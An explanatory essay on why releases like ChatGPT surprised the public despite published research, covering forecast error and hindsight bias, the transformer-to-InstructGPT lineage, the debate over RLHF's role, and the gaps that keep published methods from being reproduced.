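# Why AI releases surprise people when the research behind them was public

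## What counts as a surprise, and what counts as public

Releases of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often surprise people even when researchers published the methods well before. The best-known case is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra, 2023) quotes journalists who called it "breathtaking", "dazzling" and "astounding". Yet OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, an earlier model whose methods were already published, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. The underlying model had finished training early that year. Whether the surprise is strange depends on what outsiders could learn from the published work and on who was surprised.

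### Some vocabulary

A language model is a program that predicts text. It computes a probability for each possible next word, and it can write whole answers by picking one, adding it to the text and predicting again. The predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design in which the program computes, for each word, how strongly the other words in view should affect how that word is interpreted. Google invented transformer language models in 2017. The Decoder noted in *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT 'not particularly innovative'* that they had been common for years by the time ChatGPT came out.

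Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model makes predictions about an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters when the predictions are wrong. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a kind of fine-tuning that pushes the model towards answers people prefer. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had human trainers write conversations, playing both user and assistant, and fine-tuned the model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that predicts which reply a person would prefer, and used its scores to adjust the chatbot over several rounds.

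A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download and run its trained parameters. ChatGPT was not open-weight; people used it through OpenAI's website.

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as solve a class of problems at a stated success rate. Researchers usually measure capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. MMLU and MATH are two benchmarks that come up often in the record of AI forecasts. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and guessing scores about 25%. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and the best model solved about 7% of them when the benchmark appeared in January 2021. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on MATH. Benchmark scores depend on the test conditions, though, and Matthew Barnett,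 commenting on Cotra's essay, pointed out that the students had one hour for twenty problems and had to calculate by hand.

A score of 60% also says little about what a model could do at work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, therefore uses a different measure, the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define it as the time people typically take over tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, starts from an estimate of how long a human expert needs for each task. The testers then fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the AI's successes and failures:

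P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here t is the expert's time, and a and b are numbers fitted for each AI. The horizon is the t at which P equals one half, which happens when log t = a/b. The horizon is measured in human time, so an AI with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 2. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold increase may reflect a modest gain in ability or a large one. The measure also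 works less well for the most capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

### Four senses of "public"

People who call a piece of AI research public may mean any of four things:

1. Described: somebody has explained the method in a paper or post that outsiders can read.
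2. Reproducible: outsiders with enough skill, data and computing power could build an equally good system from what is in print.
3. Usable: people outside the developer can use the system itself, through a website, a paid connection for programmers or a download. This moment is the release.
4. Noticed: the people whom the system affects know that it exists and roughly what it can do.

These do not always happen in order. Anyone with the right hardware can use an open-weight model, but if the developer keeps the training data secret, nobody else can reproduce it. A usable model can also attract little comment. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) reports that OpenAI announced text-davinci-003 on the Monday of the week ChatGPT came out. That model belonged to the same GPT-3.5 series and was also trained with human feedback, but it was ChatGPT,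 released that Wednesday, that was called "astounding". Two days is too short a gap to prove that the earlier model would have stayed obscure, but it does show that producing a model of this kind and causing a sensation are separate events.

Even a company's own employees can be slow to notice a release. *The Atlantic* reported that many OpenAI employees who had not worked on ChatGPT, including some in safety roles, did not realise the company had launched it (quoted in Willison, 2023).

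Reproducibility is the sense people dispute most. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that ChatGPT's techniques were "not particularly innovative" and that OpenAI was not particularly ahead of other laboratories. NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* attributes the remark to the many similar tools other groups had built. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, agreed about the technology but noted that Meta had released two comparable language models in 2022 and had withdrawn the demonstration of one, Galactica, after three days because its answers were so biased and ill-informed. Rivals could evidently reproduce the method but had not yet reproduced the result.

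### Six kinds of observer

The developer's own staff know the most about a model, but after months of using it they find it less surprising. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told *Forbes* that "None of us were that enamored by it" and that nobody there had found it really useful (quoted in Willison, 2025). Sandhini Agarwal, also of OpenAI, said that people who work on such models all day forget how surprising they can be to outsiders.

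Other researchers have the papers but usually lack the unreleased model, and their reactions varied. Carpenter reported that AI researchers generally agreed with LeCun, but Yoshua Bengio, an equally eminent researcher, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT had surprised him "and many others". These views may be compatible, since LeCun was talking about the techniques and Bengio about what the systems could do.

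Forecasters make numerical predictions, often in tournaments, and the best of them, the superforecasters, have consistently beaten both experts and the general public. Investors put money on their expectations, which leaves some record of them. Carpenter, for example, mentions reports, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch, that Microsoft would invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. Officials must decide whether to act, and they seldom write down a probability first. Most of the general public had no expectations about chatbots in November 2022, so their surprise was real but can't be calculated, and user numbers and headlines have to serve as proxies.

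### Surprise as forecast error

Surprise is the gap between what an observer expected and what happened. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) sorts 18 mathematical definitions into four categories, two of which matter most for AI releases. One measures the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, and the other measures how much the observation changes what a person believes. In the paper's example, someone expects a sunny morning, opens the curtains and sees snow. The prediction was wrong, but the person may or may not trust the weather forecast less afterwards. Similarly, an engineer who badly underestimates how many people will try a chatbot makes a large prediction error but may learn almost nothing new about language models.

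For prediction errors there is a convenient measure. If an observer gave an event the probability p and the event happened, the surprise in bits is

surprise = −log₂ p

An event given a 50% probability carries 1 bit of surprise. One given 5% carries about 4.3 bits, one given 1% carries about 6.6, and a certain event carries none. Halving the probability adds one bit. Bits add across independent events, so four coin tosses that all land heads carry 4 bits, close to the surprise of a single 5% event.

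A large surprise does not by itself show that the forecaster was overconfident, since events with a true 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Over many such forecasts, the average surprise should be 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07, or about 0.29 bits, and only a forecaster whose average is well above that has been overconfident. An event given a 0% chance that happens anyway carries infinite surprise, which is a good reason never to forecast 0%.

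A forecast about a quantity works the same way if it includes percentiles. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra therefore gave a 20% chance to a final figure above 40 hours, and that outcome would carry 2.3 bits of surprise. Seven weeks later Cotra already considered the software forecasts much too conservative, because METR had estimated the horizon of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at around 12 hours. Calculating forecast error also requires a decent measurement of the outcome, and the 95% confidence interval on METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the year had ended that day, the true value could have been below Cotra's 20th percentile or above the 80th.

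### Why recollection is poor evidence

The formula needs the probability that the observer assigned beforehand, and people remember these probabilities badly. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) had students in Israel estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, such as his meeting Mao at least once, and fifteen more for his visit to the Soviet Union. Later, without having warned them, the researchers asked the same students to recall their estimates. Among those asked three to six months after their predictions, 84% tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Among those asked after two weeks, 67% did. The tendency to remember giving lower probabilities to events that had not happened was much weaker. In one of the paper's examples, someone who estimated 30% later remembers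 50%, which lowers the calculated surprise from 1.7 bits to 1.

Outside judges are no less prone to hindsight bias. The Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), part of the US Central Intelligence Agency, describes experiments that put people in the position of someone investigating an intelligence failure. In one, volunteers read 150 words about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Those told that the British had won gave that outcome a 57.2% chance, compared with 33.8% among those who did not know the result. Across six such experiments with 547 people, being told an outcome roughly doubled its apparent probability on average, which removes about one bit of surprise. In related experiments, telling people about the bias and asking them to compensate made no difference.

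Anyone looking back through the AI papers of early 2022 is in the same position as the volunteers who knew who had won. The path from InstructGPT to ChatGPT is now easy to see, and the many published methods that led nowhere have been forgotten. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor, wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

Adding back the surprise that people forget would not reliably correct their memories, because memory errs in more than one direction. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), participants' recalled expectations drifted towards the outcome, yet they rated that outcome as less foreseeable after it happened than before. The feeling of surprise is also an unreliable guide, since it depends partly on how sure a person was beforehand. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*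 (2020) examines this link.

LeCun and Bengio both made their remarks after the launch, so the remarks are weak evidence of what either expected. A dated forecast is better evidence if the forecaster states a number and the outcome is unambiguous, two conditions set by the Center for the Study of Intelligence. Cotra observed in 2023 that AI researchers rarely register predictions, so the good evidence covers few people and few questions.

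### Surprised at what?

Even a carefully recorded forecast may be wrong on one point and right on another. The simplest kind of surprise is about capability. In a 2021 contest, superforecasters expected the best model of June 2022 to solve about 13% of the MATH problems, but one solved 50%. The result was also a surprise about timing, because the forecasters had expected a score of about 50% in 2025. The two kinds of surprise are hard to separate here, because the paper reporting the 50% score appeared one day before the contest's deadline. If it had appeared a few days later, the 13% forecast would have looked far more accurate.

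People can be surprised by how much a system costs to build or run. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost roughly $100–180 million. Cotra thought this was a massive underestimate and expected a run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Someone could foresee every new capability and still be wrong about costs, which help determine what companies and countries can afford to compete.

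The last thing that can surprise people is a release's popularity, which was the main surprise for OpenAI's staff. Some of them ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to the account that Willison reproduced in 2023. The company announced a million within five days. John Schulman, one of ChatGPT's developers, had expected people to find it intuitive and had expected it to gain a following, but nothing like its mainstream success. The figures deserve some caution because the story of the pool comes from one employee, and AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* could trace the million only to a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had an interest in promoting the product. Still, the announced total would have to be ten times too high for the highest guess to have been right.

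An advance reaches the public in four steps. Researchers describe a method in a paper, and they or their rivals train a model with it. Then a version becomes useful, meaning reliable and convenient enough that people choose it for things they want done, and after that people notice. Each step can take days or years. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI's staff had the papers and the model, but they misjudged how useful it would be and how much notice it would get. Most ChatGPT users had never seen the papers or the earlier models, so to them all four steps seemed to happen in the same week.

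## From the transformer to ChatGPT

OpenAI built ChatGPT from parts that it and Google had made public over the previous five and a half years. The publication-to-release lag is the time from the first public description of a method to a widely used product built on it. For ChatGPT, that lag depends on which part counts as the method.

| Date | Step | What it added | Months before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
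| June 2017 | Transformer | Training on all the words of a passage at once | 65 |
| June 2017 | Learning from human preferences | Training towards whatever people pick out as better | 65 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Some ability at tasks nobody had trained it for | 35–47 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt | 30 |
| November 2021 | End of GPT-3's waiting list | Access for any developer in a supported country | 12 |
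| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Doing what the user asks | 10 |
| Early 2022 | GPT-3.5 finishes training | A better underlying model | 8–11 |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Dialogue, a chat window, free access for anyone | 0 |

Nobody could have foreseen a chatbot from the transformer paper, so the surprise at ChatGPT in November 2022, five years later, does not show five years of inattention. InstructGPT was the first step to combine nearly all the ingredients, and it came only ten months before ChatGPT (nine, counting from its paper in March 2022).

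### Two papers from June 2017

Before 2017 the leading language programs read text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. Each step needed the result of the one before, so extra processors did little to speed up training on a given passage. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, got rid of the running summary. Their network, the transformer, computes three lists of numbers for each word, a query, a key and a value, and combines them like this:

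Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ compares every word's query with every other word's key, which gives a relevance score for each pair. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the query and key lists, stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each word receives a weighted average of the values. The model doesn't have to process one word before starting the next, so chips that do many calculations at once can process a whole passage together. The largest version took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors. It beat the best earlier system at English-to-French translation with about a fiftieth of the computation.

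"Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reported tests on translation and grammatical parsing and did not mention chatbots. The transformer contributed to ChatGPT indirectly, by making much bigger models practical to train.

In the same month Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published a way to train a system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. Their examples were Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took them three to five seconds. A reward model learned to predict those choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards it assigns to the two clips, then

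P(the person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

so a gap of 1 between the rewards means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring clip, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The robot then practised whatever raised its predicted reward. With about an hour of human feedback it learned to do a backflip, although it is unclear how anyone would write a scoring formula for a backflip.

People can recognise a good answer to a question more easily than they can define one, just as they can with a backflip. OpenAI applied the method to language fairly soon. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces its approach to work from 2019 on continuing text in a given style and from 2020 on summaries. Anyone following this literature knew by 2019 that the two ideas from June 2017 could work together.

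### Bigger models behind a waiting list

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a transformer language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text. It trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 570 gigabytes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes eight models of different sizes, the smallest with 125 million parameters. OpenAI trained all eight on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a reader could see what size alone contributed.

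Given a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could do tasks it had not been specifically trained for. GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt included examples. On some tasks, GPT-3 beat the best systems trained specifically for them.

GPT-3's abilities surprised many specialists some 30 months before ChatGPT's surprised the public. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion whose participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more data. The Decoder noted that the professional community never embraced ChatGPT as widely as it had GPT-3.

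OpenAI began offering GPT-3 in 2020 through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. Developers had to join a waiting list. OpenAI employees supplied the first names on it, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this tilted the user base towards the company's own networks. Even so, VentureBeat reported that by March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps. OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, but it still reviewed apps before they went live and banned several kinds of content, including political campaigning (OpenAI, 2021).

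For a full year before ChatGPT, any programmer in a supported country could sign up and try GPT-3, and some of the public must have used it inside other products without knowing. But GPT-3 was awkward to use.

### InstructGPT

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and a request can be continued in many ways. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3's reply was a reasonable continuation, since a document that opens with one story assignment may contain others, but it was no use to somebody who wanted a story.

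To get from one to the other, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three steps.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote good responses to requests, some from customers and some of their own invention, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. A separate model with 6 billion parameters learned to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score, using essentially the 2017 formula.
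3. Reinforcement learning. The model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person rated anything at this stage.

Left alone, the third step tends to go wrong, because the reward model has seen only a sliver of all possible answers and may give a very strange one a very high score. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the model that came out of step 1:

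adjusted reward = r − β · log(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new model and the step 1 model assign to the answer, and β sets how strict the penalty is. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 2.3β.

The raters, also contractors, then compared the models' answers to requests from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples. On tasks where the answer was supposed to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

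Customers had written these requests for an instruction-following model, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team repeated the comparison with requests that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself and got much the same result. Raters who had produced no training data also agreed.

This did not make the small model cleverer than the big one. Tuning actually lowered scores on several standard benchmarks, and the team had to mix ordinary pretraining text back in to recover most of the loss. The raters were rewarding a model for doing what they had asked. It was also cheap. Training the large InstructGPT took about 65 units of computation for the first and third steps together, and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the tuning added less than 2%. (The unit is the petaflop/s-day, a day's work at a million billion operations per second.)

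Anyone who read the paper in March 2022 could have concluded that existing models could be made far more useful. Ouyang and colleagues say almost exactly that when they report that human feedback did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. The paper gave much less reason to expect that chatting with models would become so popular. When contractors sorted a sample of customers' requests by type, 46% asked for a piece of writing and only 8% were chat. But those customers were developers and their contacts, not the general public.

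### What was new on 30 November 2022

Several things changed between that paper and ChatGPT. The underlying model was better, since ChatGPT started from the GPT-3.5 series and the InstructGPT of the paper from GPT-3. The training data was different too. OpenAI mixed its trainers' conversations with the old InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. The launch post shows what this bought with a question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT played along and reported that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI picked the example, of course, but it matches a fault that Ouyang and colleagues had already reported in InstructGPT, which tended to accept false premises. (Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several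 theories.)

The remaining changes made the model easier to access. People could use ChatGPT for free in a chat window on a website and ask follow-up questions, without waiting for an invitation or knowing how to program. Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* credits ChatGPT with turning the prompt from a text for the model to finish into a question for it to answer. InstructGPT had already made that change for developers, but most people first encountered it in ChatGPT.

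The people who made ChatGPT said openly that little of it was new. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *MIT Technology Review* in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. John Schulman said the models' raw abilities did not differ much on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Liam Fedus said the team had not wanted to oversell ChatGPT as a fundamental advance, although the conversational data helped a great deal.

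Yann LeCun said that little in ChatGPT was new, which agrees with OpenAI's own account. He also called it "well put together" and "nicely done", and Carpenter quotes a later tweet in which he explained that he was disputing the public's belief that ChatGPT was far ahead of everyone else. LeCun's argument explains why specialists were calm about the technique, but not why a well-assembled version of familiar technology attracted so many people.

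### What OpenAI's staff expected

Staff at OpenAI also underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. The highest guess in their betting pool was a tenth of the million users who came. *The Atlantic* reported the pool and, according to Tech Policy Press, had interviewed ten current and former employees. Techyes (2024) instead describes a Slack poll in which most guesses lay between 10,000 and 50,000, and a suggestion of a million was called wildly optimistic. There may have been two polls, or people may remember one poll differently. In both accounts, nearly everyone guessed too low by a factor of ten or more. Sam Altman's own expectation was off by about as much. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that he told an audience in January 2023 he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

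These recollections may be unreliable, but the company's conduct before the launch also suggests that it didn't expect ChatGPT's success. According to Willison, citing *Forbes*, OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on specialised ones and reversed course only in November. The team then got it ready in a two-week sprint. Nick Turley, who worked on the launch, told Techyes that nobody expecting a big deal would choose to ship right before a winter holiday. OpenAI would probably also have told more of its safety staff if it had foreseen a million users in five days. Kahn raises a more cynical reading, that OpenAI was raising money at the time and wanted attention. OpenAI called the timing a coincidence, and it could have wanted attention without expecting this much.

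Accounts differ on what the early testers thought. Greg Brockman told Kahn that they had not taken to ChatGPT as OpenAI had hoped, because they did not know what they were supposed to talk to it about. Schulman told Heaven that testers had positive impressions, and Fedus said the private test had given the team confidence that people might enjoy it. The three may have had different testers in mind. If Brockman is right, even trying the finished product did not reveal how popular it would be, and reading the papers is unlikely to have revealed more.

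Three months after the launch the staff still had no explanation. Leike said of ChatGPT's spread, "we don't understand. We don't know."

### How much did RLHF matter?

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 preferences paper and a co-author of InstructGPT, argued in an online debate in early 2023 that ChatGPT had such an impact because language models could do much more than people thought. In Christiano's view, most people had missed the progress since GPT-3, and many had never appreciated GPT-3 itself. Then OpenAI released a conversational assistant that anyone could try, and they all found out at once. Christiano thought they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 was released if not before. RLHF, in this account, had little to do with the impact, and a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good example dialogues, with no reward model, would have had a very similar effect.

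The mismatch explains the public's surprise about capability well, and it fits the makers' remark that benchmark scores had barely changed. The staff knew what the model could do, so it can't explain their surprise in the same way. They may have misjudged how little everyone else knew.

Christiano's critics in the debate gave most of the credit to RLHF, which one of them called approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. That description is wrong, since the underlying model, the dialogue data and the access had all changed too. Their better argument was that outrageous statements had been the main trouble with earlier chatbots, and that writing enough example dialogues to prevent them would be laborious. BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in the summer of 2022, fits this description. Carpenter recalls a barrage of bad press over its incoherent, offensive and conspiratorial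 answers. So making a chatbot public is not enough to cause a sensation. Christiano replied that earlier chatbots ran on far weaker models than GPT-3.5, and we can't tell from BlenderBot 3 which explanation is right.

The InstructGPT experiments offer some evidence on the question. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a model that had gone through step 1 only, and raters preferred the full InstructGPT to it about 73% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if RLHF had made no difference, so the later steps clearly helped. But a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were, and the test used ordinary customers' requests. A public chatbot also has to cope with people who are trying to make it misbehave, and average quality may be a poor guide to how well it does that. The critics cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose behavior in February 2023 they considered commercially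 hopeless, as a strong model without RLHF, but their argument relied on outsiders' guesses about how Microsoft had trained it.

A cleaner test would put two versions of GPT-3.5 in the same free chat window, one fine-tuned with RLHF and the other only on example dialogues. Nobody in the debate could point to such a test. The remaining evidence is weak, but it suggests that access and a strong underlying model explain how many people could be impressed, and that RLHF explains how rarely the chatbot gave embarrassing answers.

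Researchers outside OpenAI also disagreed about how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had achieved. Liang (2023), in *The Impact and Future of ChatGPT*, described learning from ChatGPT that making a model behave well and making it good at its tasks are the same problem. This surprise was about usefulness, and the InstructGPT paper had published the evidence for it nine months before the launch. Huyen, in a 2023 explainer, complained that people who credited ChatGPT's success to scale or to the chat window were overlooking RLHF, and described tuning as unlocking abilities that the pretrained model already has but that users struggle to reach through prompts. LeCun was less impressed, writing in a tweet that Digital Trends reproduced that RLHF "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes without actually fixing the problem".

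Christiano had a personal stake in the question. Much of the early work on human feedback was meant to make AI safer, and if RLHF made ChatGPT a success, that work had also helped start a commercial race. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" over ChatGPT, and Microsoft agreed to put as much as $10 billion more into OpenAI. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. But the critic was counting total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that.

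Christiano and the critic still disagreed about how much the money would speed up AI. Christiano roughly guessed that without the ChatGPT release, AI as capable as people would arrive one to four weeks later, while the critic guessed closer to eight to sixteen weeks. The race followed from the surprise, so it cannot explain why the public was astonished, but it does show what rivals and investors learned. Google had invented the transformer and Microsoft had been funding OpenAI since 2019, so neither needed a chatbot to find out that language models worked. They learned from ChatGPT's release how many people wanted to use one.

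## What papers leave out and what developers hold back

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper gave the number of prompts in each training step and the formula for the penalty used in training, but OpenAI did not release the training data or the model's weights. Anyone who wanted to build the same model had to work out what was missing. Such research can fairly be called public only if the missing parts were easy to work out, which was not always the case.

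### Rebuilding a model from its paper

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an unusually clear test. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, with a report on the training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the model level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times. Each answer earns a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the algorithm compares r with the rewards of the whole group:

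advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

Two months later a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. DeepSeek had also tried its method on that model and scored 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The team's first run scored 30%, according to *DAPO* (2025). The team then made five changes, one after another.

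| Change | Why it helps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (basic GRPO) | | 30% |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | Sound reasoning no longer counts as wrong for running out of room | 36% |
| Loosen the cap on raising a word's probability | Rare words get a chance, so the answers stay varied | 38% |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | The model learns to be brief without a sudden cut-off | 41% |
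| Give every word equal weight, not every answer | Long answers count in full, whether good or bad | 42% |
| Skip questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong | Every remaining question teaches it something | 50% |

The last change follows from the formula. If all 16 answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. None of these fixes is very deep, but together they raised the team's score from well below DeepSeek's to slightly above it, in half as many training steps.

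The team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its report. We can't be sure that DeepSeek used the same fixes, and differences in training data may account for some of the gap. *VAPO* (2025), another paper on reasoning models, credits DeepSeek with making its algorithm public, and DeepSeek did publish the formula, though not the full training recipe.

A rival who knew every useful method would still not know which combination to use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computation several well-known improvements saved in training small language models. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in computation, but combining the improvements produced a 7.9-fold reduction.

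*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 developers and found that training data is among the subjects they disclose least about. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the questions before.

Papers also tend to leave out failed attempts. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 published innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett could count only the computation in the experiments the papers described, and warned that the true amount might be much larger. Rivals who don't know about the failed attempts may have to repeat them. DeepSeek disclosed more about its failures than most developers, and *Modeling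 Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses its R1 model as an example of a project with recorded failures.

Engineering at scale is harder to copy from a paper. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop, and several of those did the same mathematics more efficiently. But testing them properly took a lot of hardware, which most readers don't have.

Some knowledge never gets written down. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge-sharing at work, gives awareness of past failures and informal rules of thumb as examples, and quotes Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". In physics, *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) describes newcomers who follow a published scaling law past the point where a mechanical or thermal limit takes over, because only experienced people know where that point is. In AI, much of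 this knowledge concerns training settings. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD, an older training algorithm, when they processed more than 128 examples at a time, but another group had nearly matched the standard algorithm with SGD after finding the right settings.

Academics who test other people's models also leave things out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models. Only 21% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on.

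### Advances that look small in small tests

Even a complete paper can mislead readers who can only afford to test its method on a small model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that some innovations have larger effects at larger scales, which makes them hard to spot in small experiments.

The transformer is the most important example. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the main design it replaced, by asking how much computation each needs to reach the same accuracy. Suppose the old design's avoidable error falls as C^−α when its training computation C grows, and the new design's falls faster, as C^−α′. Then the new design's advantage also grows with computation:

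advantage ∝ C^(1 − α/α′)

If α/α′ were 0.8, a millionfold increase in computation would multiply the advantage by about 16. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The researchers estimated the advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 computing budgets and 352-fold for an early-style transformer at 2023 budgets.

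The last figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. But the direction of the result agrees with earlier work. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale, so a cheap replication could have favoured the wrong design.

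Even specialists made this kind of mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data. In 2022, a team at DeepMind published a different rule that called for much more data. The two rules perform similarly at the sizes OpenAI had tested but diverge at larger ones. OpenAI hadn't hidden anything, and later work blamed the error partly on how small its test models were.

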